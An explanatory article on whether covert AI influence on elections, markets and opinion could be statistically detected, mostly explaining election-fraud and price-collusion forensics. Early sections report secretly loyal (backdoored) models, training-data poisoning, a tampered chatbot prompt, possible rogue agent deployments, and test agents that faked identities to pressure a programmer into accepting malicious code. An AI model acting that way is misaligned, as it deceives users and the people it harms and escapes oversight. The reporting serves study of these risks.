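# Could covert large-scale AI influence on world events be statistically detected?

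## What is covert AI influence, and what would a test have to show?

Covert AI influence is influence through AI systems on what people believe or do, with its source or purpose hidden from them. Governments, parties and companies planted stories and posed as ordinary citizens long before AI, and statisticians have long searched vote counts, prices and research data for traces of manipulation. AI mostly changes the reach and cost of such influence. One chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people, and one operator can run thousands of accounts. Whether influence on that scale would show up in data about elections, markets, science or public opinion is partly a statistical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of influence.

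Most influence is open and benign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, distinguishes manipulation, which moves people toward a goal without their full awareness, from rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument. It notes that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. A test for covert influence can mostly avoid this dispute, because even a true argument is covert if it comes from a paid account posing as a neighbour.

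Hiding a slant can also make influence more effective. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The model persuaded participants less if they had first read a warning that its training data leaned toward the party they opposed.

### Four places it could come from

The best documented source of covert AI influence is people who run campaigns with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, that wrote social media posts for a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute. The operators told the model to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Such campaigns clearly exist, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic evidence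 that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it works better than human-made material outside the laboratory. Only around 1% of flagged misleading content on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure covers only content that somebody noticed and classified, so it is weak evidence about campaigns that went unnoticed.

A developer, an insider or an outside attacker could instead give a widely used model a hidden aim. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Researchers have trained such loyalties into openly downloadable models as proofs of concept, and audits that question the model without looking inside it fail to detect the loyalties.

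Deployed products offer fewer and cruder examples. On May 14, 2025, someone made an unauthorized change to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media reported in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI then promised checks to stop employees from altering Grok without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Two months later a newer version, Grok 4, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that xAI called this an unintended by-product of information the model had about its own origins. The idea that a major chatbot has a deliberate, well-hidden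 loyalty is still conjecture.

Outsiders can also try to slant a model by flooding the web with text for it to learn from. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, apparently to reach the programs that gather training data. Some evidence suggests that this has limited success. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. But the test used falsehoods that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had already fact-checked, so it is weaker evidence about slants that nobody has catalogued.

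A model might also pursue an aim that no person gave it. The idea that this could influence world events is conjecture, though some evidence bears on it. METR, which evaluates AI risks, examined the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The nearest thing to an observed case came in July 2026, when agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) invented online identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code. They did it to finish a task that the testers had set, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) mentions no clear sign of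 similar activity outside testing.

Many models also share a political lean that nobody planned. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss parliament had also answered. All 66 fell in a narrow region left of the parliament's centre. Leading models from different families agreed with one another more (92.3 out of 100) than politicians of the same party did (88.6).

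A shared lean is documented, but its direction and size are harder to establish. When Barmettler put 48 real Swiss referenda to a smaller set of leading models, most of them sided with parties of the centre and centre-right. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, at about the same rate for progressive and conservative proposals. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduced the left lean in six models, but found that answers shifted a great deal when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. Models also differed in a Washington Post test, which The Decoder summarised in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Some leans have nothing to do with left and right. In *AI chatbots are at risk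 of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, the Associated Press (2026) reported that major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

A shared lean is a borderline case of covert influence, because there is no hidden purpose behind it, although the people it influences may not know where the influence came from. It matters here because it can look the same in data as a planted aim. If millions of people ask similar models similar questions and get similar answers, their opinions may drift together much as they would if somebody were steering them.

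### One large act or very many small ones

Diffuse influence consists of many small effects, none of them remarkable alone, such as a slightly warmer adjective, an omitted drawback, or the same option always listed first. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, points out that tendencies that seem harmless in isolation can add up at scale to a systematic pattern, whether somebody planted them or they arose by accident in training. In the "white genocide" episode, by contrast, anyone who asked about baseball and got an answer about South Africa could see that something was wrong, and the episode was over within hours.

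Small pushes of this kind do work in experiments. Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that favoured one view of social media. It changed what they wrote and, as Srivastav and colleagues note, their attitudes afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 1,506 participants wrote for about five minutes, their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the slant. A far weaker effect could still matter in the world. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users according to the same report, though that figure is now out of date. A slant that changed the mind of one in a thousand of those users would affect 700,000 people.

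An investigator can look for direct evidence of a single large act, such as an altered instruction, a forged video or a log entry. Diffuse influence may leave no such evidence, or none that an outsider can get. Any one of the AI's answers has an innocent explanation, so any evidence would be in aggregate data, which also changes for many other reasons.

### A test on 100 votes

Suppose a region holds 100 local votes between the same two sides, and each side is equally likely to win each one. This assumption is the baseline, which is a model or record of what the data would look like without manipulation. It predicts about 50 wins for each side, give or take about 5. An examiner who suspects that one particular side is getting hidden help decides in advance to raise an alarm if that side wins 60 or more.

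Under the baseline, the chance of k wins is the number of ways to pick k votes out of 100, divided by 2 to the power of 100. Adding this up from 60 to 100 gives 2.8%. So chance alone sets off the alarm about 3% of the time. That is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a test flags. (An examiner who would have been just as suspicious of 60 wins for the other side has a false-positive rate of nearly 6%.)

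Now let hidden influence lift the favoured side's chance in every vote from 50% to 55%. It can expect 55 wins, and it reaches 60 only about 18% of the time. This 18% is the test's power, the chance that it flags a real effect of a given size. The other 82% is the miss rate, the share of real cases that the test fails to flag. The examiner can move the threshold, at a price:

| Alarm at | False-positive rate | Power against a lift to 55% | Miss rate |
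|---|---|---|---|
| 55 wins | 18% | 54% | 46% |
| 60 wins | 3% | 18% | 82% |
| 65 wins | 0.2% | 3% | 97% |

No row is much good. With only 100 votes, a five-point lift is too close to ordinary luck.

A 3% false-positive rate doesn't make an alarm 97% likely to be genuine, because that likelihood also depends on how common interference is. Suppose the examiner runs the same check on many regions. The share of regions with real interference is the prevalence, and the share of alarms that are real is the precision. If interference is rare, 3% of the many regions without it can easily exceed 18% of the few with it, and then most alarms are false. Srivastav and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they tested detectors of hidden intentions in chatbot answers. Unless the false-positive rate was extremely low, the detectors either raised far more false alarms than real ones or missed rare manipulation.

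All these figures also depend on the baseline, which can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a perfectly open national swing gives the favoured side a 55% chance of winning each vote in half of all years and a 45% chance in the other half. Each vote alone still has even odds, but the votes now rise and fall together, and 60 or more wins turn up about 9% of the time. This common shock, an event that moves many places or people at once, has tripled the false alarms without any covert influence.

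### From odd data to a changed outcome

Say the favoured side wins 62 of the 100 votes, which happens about 1% of the time under the original baseline. The examiner has found an anomaly, a departure from the baseline too large to attribute comfortably to chance. By itself, the count supports only the first of four claims one might want to make, that the data are odd.

The next claim is that someone manipulated the votes. Even a one-in-a-million result doesn't establish this, because it rules out only luck, and a swing or a popular candidate could also produce it. The examiner needs either direct evidence of deceit or a signature, which is a pattern that a given kind of manipulation produces and innocent causes rarely do. Signatures are hard to find where people legitimately act together. Schroeder and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is difficult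 to tell from malicious coordination, and that attackers can train their AI agents to copy its statistical patterns. The Burke Institute's deceit was plain without statistics, because 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from its website were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

Proving manipulation doesn't establish whether AI was the means or the source. OpenAI could settle this for the Burke Institute's posts because the operators had used its product. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. Some seem to be machine translations of a Slavic original, judging by a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition" (*svetofor* is a Slavic word for traffic light, the usual nickname of that government). OpenAI also could not determine how a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute were connected to the operators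 in Russia. So even a company that could read the prompts achieved only partial attribution, which means showing who or what caused an anomaly. Evidence of AI use doesn't establish manipulation either, since plenty of honest people write with chatbots. If AI models share a lean, they could well cause a drift in opinion that nobody engineered.

The last claim, that the outcome changed, requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a well-documented covert operation on Twitter in 2016. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures wouldn't capture. They also note that AI could remove some of the limits on a human workforce. Most of the Burke Institute's posts drew few views.

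Failing to find an anomaly doesn't rule out covert influence. The 60-win alarm misses the lift from 50% to 55% in 82% of cases. That lift adds five wins on average, and no count can show which five. If control of the region goes to whoever wins at least 51 of the votes, the lift raises the favoured side's chance of taking it from 46% to about 82%.

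## How has election fraud been found in vote counts?

Analysts have found much hidden manipulation in vote counts, but at least one false alarm helped force a president out of office. They work with much more detailed data than the 100 wins and losses in the example above. Russia, the country they have studied most, publishes the number of registered voters, the ballots cast and the votes for each party at roughly 95,000 polling stations. Since about 2000, critics have accused its government of rigging elections, which it has always denied.

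### Turnout and vote share

Stuffing a ballot box raises both turnout and the favoured party's share of the vote. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 registered voters at a polling station vote, and 150 of them choose the ruling party, a share of 30%. If officials add 200 fake ballots for the party, turnout rises to 70% and its share to 50%. Those two figures wouldn't reveal the fraud, because plenty of honest stations have similar ones. But if officials do this at thousands of stations, adding more ballots at some than at others, a plot of the party's share against turnout will have a long smear running up and to the right from the main cluster.

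Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues drew such plots for eleven countries in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (2012). In most of them, the stations formed a single cluster. The plots for Russia and Uganda had the smear and a second cluster in the top corner, where nearly everyone had supposedly voted, and nearly all for the same side. In Russia's 2011 election to the Duma, the lower house of parliament, about 3,000 stations in that corner reported 100% of the vote for the ruling party, United Russia.

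They then worked out how much stuffing it would take to turn an ordinary plot into the real one. For each station, their model draws a turnout *a* and a vote share *v* from bell curves fitted to the main cluster, which stands for honest voting. At a fraction *f*ᵢ of stations it then adds "incremental fraud" of some strength *x* between 0 and 1. With *N* registered voters, the party ends up with

*N* × [ *a·v* + *x*(1 − *a*) + *x*^α (1 − *v*)*a* ] votes.

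The first term is the party's honest vote. The second is fake ballots cast in place of people who stayed at home, and the third is opposition votes that officials count for the ruling party. The exponent α sets how common this miscounting is compared with ballot stuffing. At the station above, with *x* = 0.2 and α = 2.3 (the value that fitted Russia in 2011), the party keeps its 150 votes, gains 100 from the 500 absent voters and takes about 9 from the opposition's 350. Turnout rises from 50% to 60%, and the party's share from 30% to 43%. At another fraction of stations, *f*ₑ, the model applies "extreme fraud", with the strength *x* close to 1, so that almost every registered voter is counted as voting for the party.

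Klimek and colleagues tried every combination of the two fractions in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that best matched the real distribution of votes. For Russia's 2011 election, the best fit had incremental fraud in 64% of places and extreme fraud in about 3%. The figures were 39% and 2% for Russia's March 2012 presidential election, and 49% and 1% for Uganda. Both fractions were zero for Switzerland and close to zero for the other countries.

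The 64% may include smearing that fraud didn't cause, because fraud is the only source of smearing in the model. Regional differences in voting can also change the shape of a plot. Canada's has two clusters because the winning Conservatives took 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and more than 40% in most other provinces. Finland's is smeared because a radical party mobilised voters in most of the country but not around Helsinki. Klimek and colleagues accept that such differences can affect the estimate of incremental fraud, but they found no innocent explanation for thousands of places with full turnout and a unanimous vote. Those places, in the top corner of the plot, are therefore much better evidence of fraud than the smear. Georgia's 2024 election produced no such corner cluster, so analysts found it practically impossible to tell regional voting patterns from falsification, according to Novaya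 Gazeta Europe's *Dream statistics* (2024).

### Shpilkin's estimate of anomalous votes

The physicist Sergei Shpilkin began analysing Russian elections in 2007, building on an idea of the American diplomat John Brady Kiesling. His method uses the same link between turnout and vote share, but it gives a number of votes. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2012), in *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis*, set it out roughly as follows:

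1. Sort the polling stations by turnout into narrow bins. In each bin, add up the ruling party's votes, and separately the votes for all other parties together.
2. Take the stations with the lowest turnout, where there is presumably little stuffing. There the two totals rise and fall in proportion. Find the ratio between them.
3. In every bin with a higher turnout, multiply the other parties' total by this ratio. The result is the vote the ruling party should have had.
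4. Subtract it from the official vote, and add up the differences over all bins.

Suppose the ruling party gets 40% of the vote at low-turnout stations, or two votes for every three that go to other parties. If the other parties have 300,000 votes at stations with 80% turnout, the ruling party should have 200,000 there. If it officially has 500,000, then 300,000 of those votes are anomalous.

Kobak and colleagues did this separately for the urban and rural parts of each region. In 2011, about 11 million of United Russia's 32.4 million votes were anomalous, and without them its share would have been about 39% instead of 49%. In the presidential election three months later, they estimated that about 7 million of Vladimir Putin's 45.6 million votes were anomalous.

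The estimate assumes that the ratio would stay the same at every turnout if nobody cheated. But if villagers vote more than city people and also like the ruling party more, honest votes will look anomalous. For this reason, Kobak and colleagues said 11 million was probably an upper estimate. When they tested for this effect by separating small villages from small towns, the figure fell only to 10.5 million. They also looked within individual constituencies, where people are more alike, and found that turnout and United Russia's share rose together in 46% of them and moved in opposite directions in only 3%.

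The method can also underestimate fraud, because it is meant to measure ballot stuffing and doesn't account for other kinds. For this reason, the analyst Ivan Shukshin called an estimate of 22 million anomalous votes for Putin in the 2024 presidential election a lower bound. Analysts have thus used the method's estimates as either upper or lower bounds, depending on which error concerned them more.

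*On statistical researches of parliament elections in Russian Federation, 04.12.2011* (2012) goes further in its criticism, arguing that odd-looking distributions can have natural explanations. It also reports "challenging" results from applying the same tests to other countries. *Elections and statistics* (2012) points out that it isn't clear whether a "false vote" includes one that a real person cast because an employer forced them to. Such a vote raises turnout and the party's share just as a fake ballot does.

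### Whole-number percentages

People who make up numbers tend to prefer round ones, so looking for an excess of round numbers can reveal fraud without any assumption about where a party's supporters live. *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2014) applied this test to seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012.

They counted the polling stations where turnout or the winner's share came within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. The margin is needed because a whole number of voters often doesn't make a whole-number percentage. At a station with 974 registered voters, for example, the closest possible turnout to 70% is 682 people, or 70.02%. The margin covers a tenth of all possible values, so without fraud, turnout would fall inside it about one time in ten, and so would the winner's share. The chance that at least one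 of them would is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

This 19% is only approximate, because arithmetic alone makes some percentages more common than others at small stations. Kobak and colleagues therefore simulated each election 10,000 times. In each run, every voter at a station decided independently, with probabilities equal to that station's official turnout and result. The simulations showed the range of counts that chance alone would produce at stations of those sizes.

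In 2000 and 2003 the real count fell well within that range. From 2004 on it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations in most years and nearly 2,000 in 2008. By a rough calculation, chance would produce about 17,000 hits among 90,000 stations, plus or minus about 120, so an extra 1,000 is more than eight times the usual variation. That extra 1,000 is only about 1% of stations, and very few tests in this field can detect an excess so small.

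The controls are what make the result convincing:

- The excess appeared for turnout and for the winner's share separately, and it was not confined to small stations.
- Tired officials might round off their ballot counts, so Kobak and colleagues removed every station with a count ending in zero. The excess barely shrank. The official forms have no percentages on them at all, so somebody had to work backwards from an attractive percentage to an unattractive number of ballots.
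- There was no excess at half-percentages such as 70.5%.
- Letting simulated voters decide in clusters of up to ten, as families might, produced no excess either.
- Elections in Germany, Poland and Spain came out almost exactly as the simulations predicted.

Around the peaks, results were scarce just below a whole number and plentiful at it and just above, as one would expect if officials wanted to reach a target. Clusters at a threshold can be useful evidence in other kinds of data too. Nearly all the peaks came from 15 of the country's 83 regions, which suggests that regional officials encouraged the fraud. An earlier paper by the same three researchers found that in eight constituencies in 2011, at least half the stations had reported the same percentage for United Russia, as exactly as whole ballots allow.

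This excess of whole-number percentages is a signature in the full sense, because it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for it. But it doesn't show how many votes were forged. A station that reports 80.00% may have invented ten votes or a thousand, and the test misses a forger who reports 79.37%. Shpilkin's method does estimate a total, but on weaker grounds. The two methods agree fairly well on where to look for fraud. When Kobak and colleagues removed the 15 regions with the most whole-number percentages, the cluster in the top corner vanished and the link between turnout and the winner's share weakened a lot.

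### The Duma election of September 2026

Russia elected a new Duma on September 18–20, 2026. Officially, United Russia won about 58% of the party-list vote, but within two days two independent news outlets had estimated its real share at 34 to 35%.

Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, describes how one of them, IStories, got its figure. IStories took stations with a turnout of 20 to 29% as the honest baseline and concluded that 18.4 million of United Russia's 30 million paper votes might be fabricated. The other outlet, Novaya Gazeta Europe, arrived at 34%. Both used Shpilkin's method, as Meduza reports in *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026), and both worked from the election commission's returns. Their agreement is good evidence that neither made an arithmetic error, but it barely supports the method's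 suitability for this election, because if low-turnout stations are a poor guide to the rest of the country, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The estimate of 18.4 million anomalous votes depends on the assumption that United Russia's honest share was 35%. The IStories figures imply about 21.5 million paper votes for the other parties. If United Russia's honest share was 40%, about 14.4 million of its votes were honest, and the anomalous part falls to 15.6 million. At an honest share of 45%, it would still be over 12 million. So a large error in the assumed share would change the estimate substantially, but the count would still look badly wrong. *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (Shukshin, 2026) reports that other analysts, using other methods, reached estimates of 9 to 18 million.

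Fraud on a large enough scale destroys the record of what honest voting would have looked like, which is a particular concern for the 2026 baseline. Leonid Volkov of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group, objected that Shpilkin's method needs a clearly defined core of honest stations, which years of growing fraud have worn away. Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) plots the change. In 2021, most stations sat in a core with 35 to 40% turnout and about 30% for United Russia. The core had disappeared in the 2024 presidential election and was back in 2026, but much smaller and thinner than in 2021.

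Online voting removes the data more directly. About 80% of Moscow's votes in 2026 were electronic, and the authorities published them without a breakdown by polling station. IStories had to leave out Moscow, along with the online votes of 32 other regions. In 2021, RFE/RL reported that Shpilkin had called online voting a black box because the authorities released only one turnout figure and a few party totals, far too little data for a distribution. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 22 million fake votes cast for Putin in presidential election* (2024) reports that analysts first calculated 31.6 million fake votes, then lowered the estimate by millions when they left out Moscow because of this problem.

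A lack of data isn't evidence of fraud. *Overview of Electoral Statistics for the 2025 Regional Head Elections* found that online voting gave incumbents no measurable advantage in the ten regions that used it. But none of the three methods works on results reported only as a single total.

### Evidence from outside the statistics

Evidence that doesn't share the method's assumptions gives better confirmation, and there is quite a lot of it for 2011. Some Russian polling stations had electronic ballot boxes that scanned and counted the votes, which left officials less room to interfere. Kobak and colleagues compared these with ordinary stations in the same constituencies and found that United Russia's share was 7.1 percentage points lower where machines counted the votes. Officials hadn't placed the scanners at random, so location may explain a little of the gap.

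The Moscow observer experiment avoided that weakness. Enikolopov and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned independent observers to 156 of the city's 3,164 polling stations for the 2011 election. They compared these stations with the rest and estimated that United Russia's true share in Moscow was at most 36%, 11 points below the official 47%. Shpilkin's method classifies about a million of the party's Moscow votes as anomalous, and removing them from the well over 4 million ballots cast in the city would lower its share to a little over 30%. The two estimates are reasonably consistent, since the experiment gives a minimum for the fraud (observers can't stop all of it) and Shpilkin's method probably gives a maximum.

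Moscow's results also changed between two elections. Large protests followed the December 2011 election, and volunteers closely watched the presidential vote in March 2012. The link between turnout and the winner's share went from strongly positive in December to negative in March. Within a typical Moscow constituency, the spread of results between stations shrank from 12 percentage points to 4. It is hard to see why neighbouring stations would become so much more alike just because Muscovites felt differently about Putin than about his party, as they may well have.

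A single document can settle whether one polling station's result was altered. In September 2026 a commission member at Moscow's station No. 2700 obtained the original tally sheet, which gave United Russia 21.5%. The election commission's system later showed 86.8%, according to Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026). Shukshin reports 73 altered results in Moscow's published data. All of them involved switching votes from one party to another and none involved stuffing, so he didn't use Shpilkin's method.

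The closest comparison of statistics with physical evidence comes from a much smaller election, for the town council of Vlasikha near Moscow in September 2024. Voting lasted three days, and officials locked the first two days' ballots in sealed bags overnight. *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025) uses photographs of the bags and transcripts of the count, in which officials read out the ballots one by one. (Makarov was a voting member of the town's election commission.) Ballots cast honestly should come out of the box in mixed order. At one station there were long runs of ballots for the same five candidates, 129 in all, and the bag from the first day had held 129 ballots. At five of the nine stations, the chance of such runs in a mixed stack was below one in a billion.

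Podlazov and Makarov report that statistics and photographs agreed at eight of the nine stations, seven fraudulent and one honest. That agreement is impressive, but the original tests gave a probability of about 0.3% at one station where someone had clearly tampered with the bags and about 0.6% at the single honest station. Only a revised test distinguished the two. One honest station is also very little data for estimating a false-positive rate. The town's online results, which allowed no such tests, were more favourable to the opposition than most of the paper ones.

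### False alarms

The Russian studies leave it unclear how often these methods wrongly flag an honest election as fraudulent. The tiny probabilities they report rule out only chance as an explanation. Measuring the false-positive rate would require testing a method on many elections known to be clean, and Kobak and colleagues had only three from outside Russia. Klimek and colleagues had nine countries besides Russia and Uganda, and their model found almost no fraud in any of them. Even if all nine elections were honest, nine correct results are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

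Tests based on Benford's law used a bad baseline for elections, because honest vote counts often don't follow the law. It describes the first digits of numbers in many datasets, such as stock prices and physical constants. The digit *d* comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Election Forensics* (Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia, 2018) explains that this tends to hold when the numbers range over several orders of magnitude. Vote counts at polling stations usually don't. If each station has about 1,000 voters and a party honestly gets between 300 and 599 votes at every station, none of its counts will begin with 1.

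Some analysts therefore turned to the second digit, which under an extended version of the law should be 0 in 12.0% of cases and 9 in 8.5%. The political scientist Walter Mebane applied this test to Florida in 2004 and Mexico in 2006, and others have used it many times since. But the predicted frequencies are very close to an even 10% each. In the example just given, honest counts spread smoothly between 300 and 599 would have almost perfectly even second digits. The standard test flags counts as suspicious when its statistic, which measures the distance from Benford's frequencies, exceeds 16.9. Because those frequencies are the wrong baseline for these honest counts, more data makes a false alarm more likely. The statistic would usually exceed 16.9 with 1,500 such stations, and would be over 1,100 with 95,000.

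Klimek and colleagues noted that no theory linked particular kinds of fraud to particular anomalies in the digits. In 2014 Kobak and colleagues described Benford tests of Russian elections as inconclusive, even though those elections had plenty of fraud.

The most damaging false alarm came in Bolivia, over a change in the reported lead rather than a pattern in the digits. President Evo Morales was running for a fourth term in October 2019 and needed a ten-point lead to avoid a runoff. At 7:50 p.m. on election night, with about 83% of the preliminary count done, he led by 7.87 points. The authorities then stopped publishing results for nearly 24 hours. When they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points.

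The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, expressed surprise at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change" in the trend. It later cited a "massive and unexplainable surge" in the last 5% of the count. On November 10, after protests had broken out across the country, the OAS released a preliminary audit that listed the late shift among several concerns, and Morales agreed to hold new elections. Within hours the heads of the army and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico.

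Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, re-examined the same data and found two problems with the OAS's analysis. The first was the baseline, which assumed that late votes would resemble early ones. The order of counting is never random. In Bolivia, voters chosen by lot count the votes at their own booth. Booths where people have more education tend to finish sooner, and those people are less likely to vote for Morales, so his share should have risen as the count went on. A similar shift occurred without fraud in Brazil in 2018, when Fernando Haddad had 27% of the first 93% of votes and over 43% of the rest.

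The second problem was worse, because the sudden jump at 95% wasn't there. Idrobo and colleagues traced it to errors in the OAS's method and computer code. So the claim failed at the first step, which was to show that the data were odd, before any argument about the cause.

This didn't end the dispute. Irfan Nooruddin, the political scientist who had done the statistical work for the OAS, defended it in several replies in 2020. Two economists, Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover, had separately compared votes from before and after the interruption and concluded that fraud had decided the election. Mebane, using his own tools, published evidence that fraudulent votes had not been decisive. Idrobo and colleagues, whose paper came out more than two years after Morales left office, also found fault with other academic claims of fraud. They showed that the pattern in the late votes can be explained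 without fraud, but they say they haven't shown that the election was clean.

### Why the Russian fraud was visible

Fraud was easier to detect in the Russian cases than in Bolivia because the forgers wrote down round percentages and unanimous votes, apparently with no idea that anyone would look for them. If they had picked whole-number percentages at 100 extra stations instead of 1,000, the excess would have been indistinguishable from the ordinary variation of about 120. They may have become more careful since. *The State Duma elections first statistical estimations*, from Russian Election Monitor, noted that the spikes at whole numbers were smaller in 2021 than before, though still well above the level of chance.

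The fraud was also very large, about a third of United Russia's votes in 2011 by Shpilkin's method. A much smaller fraud can matter just as much. Meduza's *‘One phone call, and they rewrote the number’* (2026) reports that during the 2026 count a minor party, A Just Russia, was in danger of missing the threshold for seats in the Duma, and then gained some 60,000 votes around midday on September 21. That is about a tenth of a percent of the national vote, too little to show up in a plot of turnout against vote share. The analyst Stanislav Andreychuk noticed it only because he could follow the count as it came in.

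The analysts also had data from tens of thousands of polling stations, including some where officials had probably counted honestly. They needed those stations to compare with the others, much as a risk-limiting audit needs the paper ballots. They could not have detected fraud from United Russia's national total of 49% in 2011 alone.

These methods are all designed to detect interference with ballots, not AI influence on voters. Someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot still casts a real vote, and officials count it correctly. If this happened to a similar share of voters everywhere, the whole cluster of stations would move a little and keep its shape. A shift like this appeared in Russia between 2021 and 2026, when United Russia's share in the apparently honest cluster rose from about 30% to about 35%. Meduza considers it reasonable, with some qualifications, to read this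 as a real gain in support. The vote counts alone can't show whether those voters came to like the party more, gave in to pressure or believed something false.

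## How have rigged prices and secret collusion been found in market data?

Analysts have used market data, like vote counts, to expose hidden schemes. Market data have the advantage that traders often leave records of what they said to one another, so a statistical suspicion can sometimes be checked against tapes and emails. In two American cases, over share quotes and executives' stock options, the statistical suspicions proved largely correct. In a third case, over the interest rate LIBOR, the statistics detected only part of the manipulation.

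### The missing eighths on NASDAQ

In the early 1990s, most US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. On NASDAQ, dealers called market makers each quoted a price to buy a stock and a higher price to sell it. The inside spread is the gap between the highest price any dealer will pay and the lowest price any dealer will accept. Customers pay this spread and dealers earn it. A typical stock had ten to twelve market makers, so one would expect some dealer to beat the others' prices by an eighth.

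Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, counted how often quotes ended in an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). Dealers who used all the fractions equally would quote odd eighths half the time. In 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, odd-eighth quotes were virtually absent, which kept the inside spread at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5. Christie and Schultz used 100 stocks of similar price and company size on two other exchanges as a baseline (Eisenbeiss, 2002).

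Economists offered several innocent explanations for why Nasdaq dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes. Christie and Schultz found that the data fitted neither differences in trading activity nor the idea that traders use coarse prices to save time haggling. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* proposed preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price on the market, so other dealers gain little business by improving their quotes. The Financial Economists Roundtable doubted that so many dealers could keep up a collusive arrangement. Some of the experts worked for one side in the dispute. Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation* describes work for the dealers that found collusion an "extraordinarily unlikely" explanation. Barclay, a consultant to the investors suing the dealers, found in *Bid-ask spreads and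 the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (1997) that spreads were much wider where dealers avoided odd eighths.

The best statistical evidence came from comparing NASDAQ with Instinet, a private trading system open to dealers but closed to ordinary investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) analysed more than 18 million NASDAQ quote updates. The *Appendix* to its 1996 report shows that when a dealer's own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart, the dealer used odd eighths less than 5% of the time. When the prices were closer, the dealer used odd and even eighths about equally. But on Instinet, dealers freely used odd eighths for the same stocks that they quoted only in even eighths on NASDAQ. Trades were of similar size on both systems, so the stocks themselves and the cost of dealing in them are unlikely to explain the difference.

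Dealers also stopped avoiding odd-eighth quotes suspiciously fast. Newspapers reported the Christie and Schultz study on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that virtually all dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched to odd eighths in unison, and that average spreads in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco fell by nearly half on May 27. The news coverage was only one cause. Three days earlier, the dealers' own regulatory body had urged about a hundred traders to narrow their spreads. One trader said on tape that he had cut the spread in Cisco to get back at a rival who had cut Microsoft's.

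Those tapes did more than the price quotes to establish intent. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) drew on about 4,500 hours of recorded calls and more than 225 depositions. One head trader, discussing the wide spreads, told another, "We might as well milk it for as long as we can." Traders testified that senior traders had taught them the convention, and that anyone who broke it could expect others to complain by phone or refuse to trade with them.

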